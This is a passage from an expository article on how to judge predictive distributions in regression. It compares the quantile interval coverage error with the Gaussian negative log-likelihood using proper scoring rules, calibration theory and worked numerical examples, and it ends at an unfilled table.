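# Quantile interval coverage error and Gaussian log-likelihood as measures of predictive uncertainty

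## Judging a predicted distribution from single outcomes

Regression models predict a number, such as a house price, from known inputs. Most output a single number for each input, but some output a whole probability distribution, and comparing these requires a measure of how good their distributions are. Machine learning papers commonly use two. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the predicted probability density at the observed outcomes, and researchers usually compute it as if every prediction were a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The quantile interval coverage error (QICE) is the average gap between the share of outcomes that land in each predicted quantile interval and the share that should land there. Han, Zheng and Zhou (2022) introduced QICE in *CARD*, together with a diffusion model for regression, which turns random noise step by step into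 a plausible outcome. They wanted a measure that didn't rely on the Gaussian assumption, which they considered very hard to verify on real data. Lower is better for both measures, but they respond to different faults, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Why a mean can be the wrong prediction

Han and colleagues give the example of a person whose weight, height, blood pressure and age are on file but whose gender is missing. The person's testosterone level then has two likely values, and the mean lies between them, where few people are. As an invented example, suppose that half of all people with these inputs have a level near 2 and half have a level near 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each. The mean is 5, but the chance that an actual outcome lies between 4 and 6 is only about 3 in 100,000, so even a perfect prediction of the mean is a value that almost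 never occurs. Predicting a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance (9.25) is also misleading, because it puts 26% of the probability between 4 and 6.

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, showed that a flexible enough network that minimises squared error on unlimited data predicts the mean outcome for each input. This can fail when an input has several correct outcomes. The joint angles of a two-link robot arm fix the position of its hand, but the arm can reach many positions with its elbow either up or down, and the average of the two correct sets of angles need not be correct. Bishop also tested a simpler case, generating 1,000 points from x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt) plus a little noise. A network with five hidden units predicted x from t very well, but one with 20 hidden units predicted t from x poorly even after careful tuning, because a middling x is compatible with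 three separate values of t. Bishop then used a network that outputs the weights, centres and widths of several normal distributions, and with three distributions it recovered all three branches.

In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) ran TabPFN v2.5, a network pre-trained to make predictions on new tables of data, on a toy dataset with two-peaked outcomes. Its predicted density followed both peaks closely, but the mean lay far from most of the data, and a symmetric interval around it would have covered mostly empty space.

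For a given input x, the conditional distribution is the true distribution of the outcome y, and the predictive distribution is the one the model outputs. The aim is for the predictive distribution to match the conditional distribution.

### One outcome per input

Each input usually occurs only once, so its predicted distribution can't be compared with a histogram of outcomes, as it could be if the same input occurred a thousand times. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024), a paper on predicting the time until an event such as death, points out that each distinct set of patient features comes with one realised event time, so nobody can check the prediction patient by patient.

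More data of the same kind does not remove the difficulty. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that no test on a finite dataset can verify that a deterministic model is right at each individual input, provided that no single input has a positive probability of occurring. Suppose that in one world y is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on x, and in another y is an exact but very jagged function of x whose values scatter in the same way. If no input repeats, datasets from the two worlds look alike, yet a model that outputs the normal distribution is right everywhere in the first world and wrong everywhere in the second. One can rule out the jagged world by assuming that similar inputs have similar distributions, but that assumption is hard to verify and helps less as the number of input variables grows. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) also note, in *A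 Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, that no method can learn the true conditional distribution from finite data without strong assumptions.

One outcome gives almost no evidence about whether its predicted interval is right, but we can pool outcomes across inputs. Suppose each of 100 inputs has a predicted interval that should contain the outcome with probability 90%. The intervals differ in position and width, but if the probabilities are right, about 90 of the 100 outcomes should fall inside their intervals. If only 70 do, at least some of the intervals are wrong, though we can't tell which ones from the count. Errors on different inputs can also cancel, so 90 hits don't guarantee that the interval for any particular input is right.

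Forecasters have long judged predicted distributions from single outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, treat the true distribution as hypothetical in practice. They follow the statistician Philip Dawid's 1984 principle that forecasts should be judged only on the pairs of forecast and outcome, regardless of how the forecasts were made.

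### From quantiles to calibration

The cumulative distribution function F gives, for any value t, the probability that the outcome is at most t. Suppose a model outputs five equally likely values: 3, 4, 4.5, 6 and 9. Then F(4.5) = 0.6, since three of the five are no larger than 4.5. A quantile converts a probability back to a value. The quantile at level α is the smallest t for which F(t) is at least α, so the quantile at level 0.5 (the median) is 4.5. At level 0.6, any value from 4.5 to 6 could be called the quantile, because F stays at 0.6 from 4.5 until just before 6. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) therefore defines a lower quantile, here 4.5, and an upper one, here 6. The two are equal when F is strictly increasing, as it is for a normal distribution. Percentiles are quantiles with the level written as a percentage.

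Coverage is the share of observed outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals. When each input has one interval, such as the one from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, this share is called the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). If 470 of 500 outcomes fall inside that interval, the PICP is 94%, against a target of 95%.

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the predicted cumulative probability at the observed outcome, u = F(y), so it doesn't require choosing an interval. If the predictive distribution is uniform between 0 and 10 and the outcome is 7, the PIT is 0.7. When F is continuous and is the true distribution, the chance that F(y) is at most p equals the chance that y is at most the quantile at level p, and that chance is p. The PIT is therefore uniform between 0 and 1. This is true for each input, whatever the shape of its distribution, so PIT values pooled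 across inputs are also uniform.

Probabilistic calibration means that the PIT is uniform over all inputs taken together. A calibrated model should have about 100 of 1,000 PIT values in each of ten equal-width bins. If the two outer bins instead hold 180 each and the eight middle bins 80 each, too many outcomes fall in the tails, and the interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile covers 64% of outcomes instead of 80%. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a U-shaped histogram like this often indicates predictive distributions that are too narrow, while a hump in the middle indicates distributions that are too wide and a slope indicates bias. QICE summarizes such departures in one number. Gneiting and Resin (2022) point out in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* that probabilistic calibration with continuous distributions implies that every interval between two quantiles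 covers outcomes at its nominal rate. A uniform PIT is necessary but not sufficient for a correct model, so statisticians have defined stronger kinds of calibration.

Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. A normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has a central 90% interval of width 3.29; with standard deviation 2 the width is 6.58, and the prediction is half as sharp. A 90% interval that catches every outcome has 100% coverage, ten points above its target, and its PIT histogram would be hump-shaped. Landsgesell and colleagues are therefore imprecise when they argue that enormous intervals are compatible with perfect calibration because hardly any outcome falls outside them. A forecast can be both wide and calibrated, but only if its width matches its stated probabilities. Gneiting and colleagues accordingly recommend the sharpest predictions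 available subject to calibration.

### Scores that favour the truth

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predictive distribution once the outcome is known. It is proper if reporting the true distribution minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. For example, suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. The squared penalty (p − y)² is proper. Its expected value is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.25 for a forecast of 90%. The absolute penalty |p − y| is not proper, because its expected value is 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so a forecaster minimizes it by claiming that rain is certain.

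The two most widely used proper scores for continuous outcomes are the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The logarithmic score is minus the log of the predicted density at the outcome, and its average is the NLL. The CRPS is the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, integrated over all values. Both scores are strictly proper under mild conditions.

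Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) state in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that when the penalty is averaged over random pairs of input and outcome, a strictly proper score has its lowest expected value if and only if the predictive distribution equals the conditional distribution at essentially every input. This holds even with only one outcome per input. However, the lowest value depends on how noisy the outcomes are, which nobody knows for real data. An average penalty of 1.5 may be nearly perfect on one dataset and poor on another, so the score can rank two models without showing how far either is from the truth. Coverage has a target that is known in advance, but models other than the true one can also hit it. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores can rank two imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data.

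### The form of the prediction

Which of these scores one can compute depends on what the model outputs. Some models output a density as a formula, such as the networks Dheur and Ben Taieb trained to output mixtures of normal distributions. TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables, outputs a density in bins, like a histogram. Other models, such as TabICLv2, also pre-trained for tables, output a list of quantiles. Han and colleagues' diffusion model outputs samples, as do weather simulations run many times from slightly different starting points.

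| Form | Coverage and PIT | NLL of the prediction itself | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (formula or bins) | Direct, from the cumulative distribution | Direct | Closed form for normal distributions and their mixtures; otherwise numerical |
| List of quantiles | Direct for intervals between listed quantiles; PIT only to the nearest interval | Needs an interpolated density | Approximate, from the quantile scores |
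| Samples | Approximate, from the rank of the outcome among the samples | Needs a fitted density | Direct, from distances |

The quantile score in the table multiplies the distance between the outcome and a predicted quantile at level α by α if the outcome is above the quantile, and by 1 − α if it is below. If the predicted 90th percentile is 10, the penalty is 1.8 for an outcome of 12 and 0.2 for an outcome of 8. Averaging this score over many levels approximates the CRPS, up to a constant factor.

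The CRPS can be computed from samples without a density. It equals the mean distance between a sample and the outcome minus half the mean distance between two samples. If the prediction consists of the values 1, 2 and 6 and the outcome is 3, the mean distance to the outcome is 2, the mean distance between two independent draws from the three values is 2.22, and the CRPS is 2 − 1.11 = 0.89.

The logarithmic score cannot be computed directly from samples because samples have no density, so the evaluator has to choose a shape for the density. The usual choice is a normal distribution with the samples' mean and variance, which gives the Gaussian NLL. This score can be computed for any prediction that yields a mean and a variance, whatever the prediction's real shape. QICE needs only quantiles, so it can be computed for all of these predictions too.

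### A running example

A small example can illustrate all of these measures. Let x be standard normal and, given x, let y be normal with mean x and variance 1. Over all inputs, y is then normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Gneiting and colleagues used this set-up in a simulation study of competing forecasters, and suggested thinking of x (they write μ) as the latest state of the atmosphere, which sums up everything a weather forecaster could know. Gneiting and Resin used it again in 2022. Unlike with real data, we know the true conditional distribution and can compare predictions with it.

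The correct forecast for input x is the normal distribution with mean x and variance 1. The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is then Φ(y − x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If x = 0.5 and y = 1.3, the outcome lies 0.8 standard deviations above the predicted mean, and its PIT is Φ(0.8) = 0.79. The 70th percentile of the forecast is 1.02 and the 80th is 1.34, so the outcome falls in the eighth of ten equally likely intervals. With x = 2, the same outcome would lie below the predicted mean and have a PIT of Φ(−0.7) = 0.24.

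The correct forecast has an expected logarithmic score of ½ ln(2πe) ≈ 1.42 and an expected CRPS of 1/√π ≈ 0.56. No other forecast based on x can have a lower expected value on either score. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and obtained averages of 1.41 and 0.56. The forecast's central 50% and 90% intervals are 1.35 and 3.29 wide for every x, and they covered 51.2% and 90.0% of the simulated outcomes. The forecast is correct by construction, so the extra 1.2 points on the 50% interval are due to chance.

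## What the Gaussian negative log-likelihood measures

The correct forecast in the running example has an expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 1.42, because the outcomes scatter around x with variance 1. If a model's expected NLL is higher, the excess comes from predicting the wrong distribution. The expected NLL splits similarly for any true density, provided that the evaluator scores the density the model actually predicts. The Gaussian NLL replaces that density with a normal one, and only part of this result still holds.

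### Entropy plus divergence

For one input, let p be the true density of the outcome and q the density that the model predicts. The expected NLL is −∫ p ln q dy. Subtracting and adding ∫ p ln p dy gives

−∫ p ln q dy = −∫ p ln p dy + ∫ p ln(p/q) dy.

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, which grows with the spread of the true distribution and does not depend on the model. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model, which is the average log ratio of the true to the predicted density at the outcomes.

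The divergence is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of ln(q/p) under p is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. The average of q/p is at most the total probability of q, which is 1, so the average of ln(q/p) is at most ln 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only if q and p agree everywhere except on a set of outcomes with probability zero. The expected NLL therefore has a unique minimum at the true distribution, which makes the NLL strictly proper.

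With many inputs, the excess NLL is the average of the divergences. Suppose a forecaster in the running example ignores x and always predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The divergence is 0.10 at x = 0, where the forecast is too wide, and 1.10 at x = 2, where it is also off-centre. The average over all inputs is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35, which raises the expected NLL from 1.42 to 1.77.

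Every proper score splits in this way (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025). *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* calls the expected penalty of the true distribution the entropy function and the rest the divergence. It attributes the entropy to noise in the data and the divergence to the model's limited knowledge. Dawid derives the same two quantities from a decision problem in which a forecaster picks the action that minimizes the expected loss under the forecast, and the score is the loss from that action. If the loss is squared error, the best action is to report the mean, and the divergence is the squared difference between the predicted and true means. Squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because this divergence is zero for every prediction with the right mean.

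Waghmare and Ziegel trace the general theory from McCarthy's 1956 result for finitely many outcomes to a complete characterization by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery in 2007. An earlier version of that work, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, ties every proper score to a convex function. For a yes-or-no event and the logarithmic score, written as a reward, the function is G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The expected reward of a forecast is the height, at the true probability, of the tangent to this curve at the forecast probability. The tangent lies below the curve except where they touch, so the expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability. The gap between the curve and the tangent at the true probability is the KL divergence. If the true chance of rain is 70%, the expected reward is −0.61 for a forecast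 of 70% and −0.76 for a forecast of 90%, a gap of 0.15.

### From samples to a normal density

For a model that outputs samples, the evaluator computes the Gaussian NLL at one input by inserting the samples' mean μ and variance σ², with the observed outcome y, into the negative log of the normal density:

½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

If the samples are 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the sample variance is 7. An outcome of 3 scores 1.89, and an outcome of 6 scores 2.53. The evaluator repeats this for every test point and averages the scores. The samples affect the result only through μ and σ², so any set with mean 3 and variance 7 would give the same scores.

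The Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) is closely related to what statisticians call the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives this score as (y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ². It equals 2 × NLL − ln 2π, so the two measures always rank models the same way.

To see what the score targets, let the true distribution have mean m and variance v, whatever its shape. The expected Gaussian NLL is

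½ ln(2πσ²) + [v + (m − μ)²] / (2σ²).

For any σ², the best μ is m. With μ = m, the best σ² is v, and the minimum is ½ ln(2πev). The score is proper because no prediction has a lower expected score than the true distribution. It is not strictly proper, because every prediction with the right mean and variance reaches the same minimum. Lindgren describes such scores as targeting particular features of the distribution, which here are the mean and the variance. With many inputs, reaching the minimum requires both to be right at essentially every input.

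A score built from a mean and a variance is not necessarily proper. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion that adds the squared error to the predicted variance. Its expected value is v + (m − μ)² + σ², which is smallest at σ² = 0, so a forecaster does best by claiming complete certainty. The Gaussian NLL avoids this because it divides the squared error by the predicted variance.

### Two peaks and one normal

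Suppose that the outcome comes with equal probability from a normal distribution centred on −2 or from one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 4 + 0.0625 = 4.0625. A model that predicts this mixture exactly has an expected Gaussian NLL of ½ ln(2πe × 4.0625) ≈ 2.12. So does a model that predicts a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4.0625, although that model puts 38% of its probability between −1 and 1, where only about 3 in 100,000 outcomes fall. (Quantile intervals do separate the two predictions, because far too few outcomes land in the middle ones.)

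The true mixture and the single normal also differ in the NLL of the predicted densities themselves. The mixture's expected NLL is its entropy, 0.73, of which ln 2 ≈ 0.69 comes from the choice of peak and 0.03 from the scatter within a peak. The normal's expected NLL is 2.12, and the difference of 1.39 is its KL divergence from the truth. The mixture's density at the outcomes is therefore about four times the normal's, as a geometric mean.

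The table gives expected scores for some other predictions of the same outcomes, with exact means and variances in place of sample estimates.

| Prediction | Gaussian NLL | NLL of the prediction itself |
|---|---|---|
| True mixture | 2.12 | 0.73 |
| One normal, mean 0 and variance 4.0625 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Both peaks, but with 60% of the probability on 2 | 2.14 | 0.75 |
| Both peaks, each with standard deviation 0.5 | 2.12 | 1.04 |
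| Both peaks, each with standard deviation 0.01 | 2.12 | 310 |
| Only the peak at 2 | 64.0 | 64.0 |

The Gaussian NLL heavily penalizes a model that misses a peak, because the model's mean is wrong and its variance is much too small. The widths of the peaks barely affect the score, since they contribute little to the total variance. The Gaussian NLL also ranks the single normal ahead of the nearly correct prediction with 60/40 weights. It penalizes the 60/40 prediction because shifting probability from one peak to the other moves the mean by 0.4, but it doesn't penalize the single normal for putting probability in the gap between the peaks.

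### Current use and the reasons for it

Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, train diffusion models to predict a distribution for the noise at each step, whereas earlier models predicted only its average. They evaluate these models on standard regression datasets, simulated physical systems, temperature forecasts and depth estimation from photographs. To compute the NLL, they fit a normal distribution to the mean and variance of the samples. They acknowledge that the predictions may not be normal, but justify the choice on the grounds that the criterion is commonly used and describes the fit of the mean and variance. That description is accurate, and they also report the CRPS and the coverage of 95% intervals, which depend on more than the mean and variance. Their printed formula omits the factor ½, so it gives twice the usual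 Gaussian NLL, and its values need converting before they can be compared with those from other papers.

Biggs and Willis (2026), in *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression*, combine a diffusion model with a language model that can use a written description of the data, such as "daily temperature". They compare the combination with each component alone and with a language model that predicts one point after another. For every method, they fit a normal distribution at each test point and report its NLL alongside the mean absolute error and the CRPS because the NLL "better captures overconfidence". On measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, the point-by-point language model has an NLL of 4.18 and a CRPS of 1.52, compared with 1.43 and 0.56 for the combination. Biggs and Willis interpret the inflated NLL as a sign of sharp overconfidence.

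When a prediction has a single peak, the Gaussian NLL penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the mean is right, predicting a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.81 to the expected score, while predicting 2 adds only 0.32. The penalty grows without limit as the predicted standard deviation shrinks towards zero, which also makes the score sensitive to outliers. When a prediction has several peaks, overconfidence may not raise the score. In the table above, the prediction with peaks 25 times too narrow has the same Gaussian NLL as the truth, to two decimals, because the distance between the peaks keeps the total variance large.

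Some of these models have a density that could be scored directly. For example, the language model that Biggs and Willis query separately at each point outputs probabilities in bins. Fitting a normal distribution to every method's predictions allows a comparison on equal terms with methods that output only samples, but it discards any non-normal shape in the binned probabilities.

### Accuracy and spread in one number

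Even when every prediction is normal, and the Gaussian NLL is therefore the full NLL, it combines the error of the predicted mean with the mismatch between the predicted variance and the actual scatter. In the running example, where the true variance is 1, a forecast with the right mean but a standard deviation of 2 has an average NLL of 1.74. A forecast with the right standard deviation whose mean is off by 0.80 for every input has the same average NLL. The two NLLs alone are not enough to tell which forecast has which fault, but someone who needs accurate means would strongly prefer the first, because its root mean squared error (RMSE) is 1.00 and the second's is 1.28.

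A model can also partly offset an inaccurate mean by widening its distribution. If the mean is off by b and the true variance is v, the best variance to predict is v + b², the mean squared error around the predicted mean. The excess expected NLL is then ½ ln(1 + b²/v). When v = 1, a mean error of 0.80 adds 0.25 with the widened distribution, compared with 0.32 with the true variance. The widened distribution has the right spread around the predicted mean, but its expected NLL is still higher because the mean fails to use some of the available information.

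Lindgren's notes include an example in which a model's fault shows up in the NLL but barely in the squared error. He generates 20 training points whose mean falls linearly and whose variance rises steeply with x, then tests three fitted models on 2,000 new points from a wider range of x. The Gaussian NLLs below are converted from his Dawid–Sebastiani scores.

| Model | Mean squared error | Gaussian NLL |
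|---|---|---|
| True model | 6.68 | 1.46 |
| Fitted, mean and variance both depend on x | 6.99 | 1.67 |
| Fitted, only the mean depends on x | 7.39 | 3.33 |
| Fitted, constant mean and variance | 8.29 | 4.09 |

The constant-variance model's squared error is only about 10% higher than the true model's, but its NLL is 1.87 higher. Most of the NLL gap must come from the predicted spread, because the model's means are nearly as accurate as the true model's.

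### When a better likelihood is the wrong guide

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) collects cases in which the test log-likelihood is a misleading guide to what the analyst wants to know. The test log-likelihood is minus the NLL, so higher is better. A Bayesian analysis updates a prior distribution over a model's parameters with data to obtain a posterior distribution. Computing the posterior exactly is often too hard, so researchers approximate it, and many judge the approximations by test log-likelihood. The paper first criticizes this common practice.

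In one experiment, Deshpande and colleagues drew 100 points from a model in which y has mean x and a variance that increases with x. They fitted a straight line with the noise variance fixed at 1, so their model was wrong about the noise. A simple normal approximation was extremely close to the exact posterior. Inflating the variance of that approximation moved it away from the posterior but raised its log-likelihood on 10,000 test points, because the extra uncertainty about the line compensated for the noise that the model left out. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07, which excludes zero. The approximation with the highest test log-likelihood gave −0.29 to 1.99, so an analyst who selected it would have missed a real relationship between x and y.

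Deshpande and colleagues repeated the exercise without deliberately inflating the variance, using SWAG, an existing method that fits a normal distribution to the parameter values an optimizer visits. They drew 500 points from a curve, fitted a straight line, and tried five learning rates, from 0.001 to 10. The largest learning rate gave the best test log-likelihood and the worst approximation of the posterior. The exact interval for the slope was −1.96 to −1.79, but that learning rate gave −4.46 to 0.74.

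The problem can occur even when the model is correctly specified. With only ten points from a straight line, some approximations still had a reliably higher test log-likelihood than the exact posterior. With so few points, the posterior is somewhat off the true parameters, and widening it up to a point puts more probability near them. This follows from the KL identity, because the test log-likelihood estimates how close the predictions are to the process that generates the data, and the exact posterior's predictions need not be the closest. With enough data and a correct model, matching the exact posterior and predicting well should converge as goals, but Deshpande and colleagues argue that essentially every real analysis uses a misspecified model.

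They also compare the likelihood with squared error. In one test they drew 100 points from a sine curve with noise variance 0.1 and fitted two Gaussian processes, flexible models that predict a normal distribution at each input. The first had a periodic structure and a noise variance fixed at 1.6. It recovered the curve, with an RMSE of 0.355. The second, whose noise level was fitted, missed the curve and had an RMSE of 0.737, yet its test log-likelihood was substantially higher. This can happen because a normal density with variance 1.6 or more has an NLL of at least 1.15 even if every outcome equals the predicted mean, while a normal with an RMSE of 0.737 and a constant variance equal to the square of that RMSE has an NLL of 1.11.

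Unlike that example, their other one does not depend on a deliberately bad setting. They drew 100,000 training points with x uniform between 0 and 25, and y following a Laplace distribution centred on x with variance 1. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. They used maximum likelihood to fit a normal model with the correct form for the mean, and a Laplace model with a fixed error of 0.45 in its intercept. The results on 395,000 test points were as follows.

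| Model | NLL | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, correct mean | 1.420 | 1.000 |
| Laplace noise, shifted mean | 1.389 | 1.025 |

The standard error of each NLL was 0.002, and the confidence intervals for the RMSE did not overlap. The entropy of the true distribution is 1 + ln √2 ≈ 1.347. By the identity, the normal model has an excess NLL of about 0.07 because its shape is wrong, and the Laplace model has an excess of about 0.04 because its mean is wrong. Replacing the Laplace prediction with a normal one of the same mean and variance would reverse the order, because the Laplace model's Gaussian NLL would be at least 1.44. On these data, the Gaussian NLL therefore ranks the models in the same order as the RMSE and in the opposite order to the full NLL.

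A few extreme samples can also make the two likelihoods diverge. Deshpande and colleagues cite a proof that two distributions can be close in KL divergence while their means and variances are arbitrarily far apart. Suppose the true distribution is a standard normal, and a model draws 99% of its samples from it and 1% from a normal distribution centred on 100. The NLL of the model's own density is 1.43, barely above the minimum of 1.42. The model's mean is 1 and its variance is 100, so its Gaussian NLL is 3.23. The stray samples therefore raise the Gaussian NLL much more than the full NLL. Whether this sensitivity is an advantage depends on how the samples are used, since their average would be badly wrong but their median would be almost right.

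Deshpande and colleagues recommend that analysts state their goal and choose a score to match it. They suggest squared error for a mean, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score for a mean and variance together. On this view, Gaussian NLL is a reasonable test of the mean and variance, and it misleads only when a paper presents it as a test of the whole distribution.

### Discrete outcomes

The identity assumes that the true distribution has a density. Many regression datasets have outcomes that are whole numbers, ratings or rounded prices, and for these a model can lower its NLL without getting better at predicting which value will occur. Suppose the outcome is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. A uniform density from 0.5 to 10.5 has the value 0.1 everywhere, so its NLL is 2.30. If the model instead concentrates the same probabilities in strips of width 0.01 around the ten numbers, the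 density at each number becomes 0.1/0.01 = 10, and the NLL drops to −2.30. With strips one millionth wide it is −11.5, and narrower strips lower it without limit. All these densities assign 10% probability to the unit interval around each number, so the NLL falls only because the model puts its density closer to the permitted values.

Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, at a 2005 workshop in Southampton. They suggest scoring the predicted probabilities of the permitted values, which gives 2.30 in the example however narrow the strips are. They also suggest the alternative of using a score based on the cumulative distribution, such as the CRPS, which narrower strips cannot improve without limit.

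A model that outputs a single normal distribution has little opportunity to lower its score by concentrating density on the exact values the outcome can take. If the outcome at an input can take several values, its variance v is positive, and the expected Gaussian NLL cannot fall below ½ ln(2πev). For the ten equally likely numbers, v is 8.25 and the minimum is 2.47. The score has no lower bound only at inputs where the outcome is certain, because the model can then put its mean on the exact value and shrink its variance towards zero. Models that output mixtures or fine bins can exploit permitted values at any input, so anyone who scores their own densities should first check whether the outcomes repeat.

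### The case for the log-likelihood

Despite these problems, the log-likelihood is a standard measure for good reasons. The log-likelihood is strictly proper when the evaluator uses the predicted density. Its average over a test set estimates its expected value without any assumption about the model. Deshpande and colleagues note that this needs only independent test points from the same source and a finite expected value. The standard deviation of the individual scores gives a confidence interval for the estimate. If two models share the test points, Lindgren recommends analysing the difference between their scores at each point.

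The logarithm is also hard to replace with another function of the density. Gneiting and Raftery show that the predicted density itself is not a proper score. A forecaster who believes that the outcome follows a standard normal distribution expects a score of 0.28 for reporting that distribution and 0.38 for reporting a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5, and so expects to score higher by exaggerating certainty. They cite a 1979 theorem by José Bernardo on local scores, which depend on the prediction only through its density at the observed outcome. Under regularity conditions, every proper local score is a multiple of the log density plus a term that the forecaster cannot influence.

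Bernardo considered locality a virtue because he thought only the probability that a scientist gave to what happened should count. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable. A local score depends on the prediction only through its density at the outcome, so two predictions with the same density there have the same score even if one puts the rest of its probability nearby and the other far away. Meteorologists have therefore often preferred scores that take distance into account, such as the CRPS. The choice depends on whether a near miss is useful to the user. The Gaussian NLL is not local when the prediction isn't normal, because it uses the mean and variance of the whole prediction, so Bernardo's argument does not support it in that case.

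Another argument for the NLL is that researchers can use it for both training and evaluation. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters with the lowest NLL on the training data, and Gneiting and Raftery treat it as one of a larger family of methods that minimize a strictly proper score. If the model family contains the true distribution, the estimates approach the true parameters as the data grow.

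*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a method for calibrating groups of classifiers, uses the NLL as its primary test metric because the NLL is strictly proper. The method minimizes the NLL on held-out data to tune two constants, one for each classifier's confidence and one for the disagreement among classifiers. On text classification tasks, it lowered the test NLL by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods and shrank the label sets needed to include the right answer by up to 20%. The classifiers output a probability for each class, so the NLL scores the prediction itself and a model cannot inflate a density. A regression study that fits a normal distribution to samples has neither safeguard in full, and its NLL is strictly proper only if the predictions really are normal.

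## How the quantile interval coverage error is computed

Han and colleagues proposed the quantile interval coverage error (QICE) to avoid the Gaussian assumption. They started from the coverage of a single interval, pointed out a weakness in that measure, and used ten intervals instead.

### Coverage of a single interval

For N test points, the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP) is

PICP = (1/N) Σₙ 1[lowₙ ≤ yₙ ≤ highₙ].

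Here yₙ is the outcome for input n, lowₙ and highₙ are two predicted percentiles for that input, and 1[…] equals 1 if the outcome lies between them and 0 otherwise. Han and colleagues use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, so their target coverage is 95%.

Researchers still report PICP. *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026), which predicts quantiles with sums of many decision trees, evaluates the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile, with a target coverage of 90%. It reports the PICP, the average interval width divided by the range of the data, and a score that combines width and coverage. It explains that it uses three measures because no single one is the accepted standard for intervals.

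Han and colleagues object that an interval can have the right coverage in the wrong place. Suppose that the predicted 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the 1st and 96th percentiles of the true distribution. The interval between them covers 95% of outcomes, but 1% of outcomes fall below it and 4% above it, when 2.5% should fall on each side. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, a normal prediction with mean −0.29 and standard deviation 1.04 has this fault and still has a perfect PICP. A prediction that gets the two end percentiles right and everything between them wrong also has a perfect PICP.

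### From one interval to ten

QICE replaces the single interval with M intervals that should each contain the same share of outcomes. Han and colleagues use M = 10. For a model that outputs samples, the steps are:

1. For each test input, draw many samples from the predictive distribution.
2. Find the 10th, 20th, …, 90th percentiles of the samples. These nine boundaries create ten intervals, of which the lowest contains everything below the 10th percentile and the highest everything above the 90th.
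3. Find the interval that contains the observed outcome.
4. Over all test inputs, compute the share rₘ of outcomes that landed in interval m.
5. Average the absolute gaps between these shares and 1/M:

QICE = (1/M) Σₘ |rₘ − 1/M|.

A model that outputs quantiles or a formula for its predictive distribution doesn't need the sampling step. The interval boundaries depend on the input, so the same outcome value can fall in different intervals.

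As an invented example, suppose that 200 outcomes fall into the ten intervals, from lowest to highest, 31, 22, 17, 14, 13, 15, 16, 18, 21 and 33 times. Each interval should contain 20. The gaps add up to 54 outcomes, which is 27% of the test set, so the average gap per interval is 2.7%. (Even a perfect model would rarely score zero on 200 outcomes, because its counts vary by chance.)

Each rₘ is the PICP of one interval. Since the ten intervals together contain every possible outcome, a shortage in one always means a surplus in another, and both add to the error. The shifted prediction above had a perfect PICP, but 5.3% of outcomes fall in its lowest interval and 14.8% in its highest, with shares rising steadily in between, so its QICE is 2.3%.

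Han and colleagues describe QICE as PICP with finer granularity, which is true in the middle of the distribution. In the tails, QICE with ten intervals is coarser than the PICP of the 95% interval, because the lowest and highest intervals each contain a tenth of the predicted probability and QICE doesn't depend on where in them the outcomes fall. If every interval contains exactly 10% of outcomes, the QICE is zero, but the PICP of the 95% interval can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. People who need reliable extreme quantiles should look at both QICE and PICP.

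### Worked examples

The table gives the exact percentage of outcomes in each interval for three wrong predictions. The first two are for the running example, where the outcome is normal with mean x and standard deviation 1. One has the correct mean but a standard deviation of 2, and the other has the correct standard deviation but a mean that is 0.80 too high for every input. The last column is for the outcomes with peaks at −2 and 2, when the model predicts a single normal distribution with the correct mean and variance.

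| Interval | Doubled spread | Mean 0.80 too high | One normal for two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
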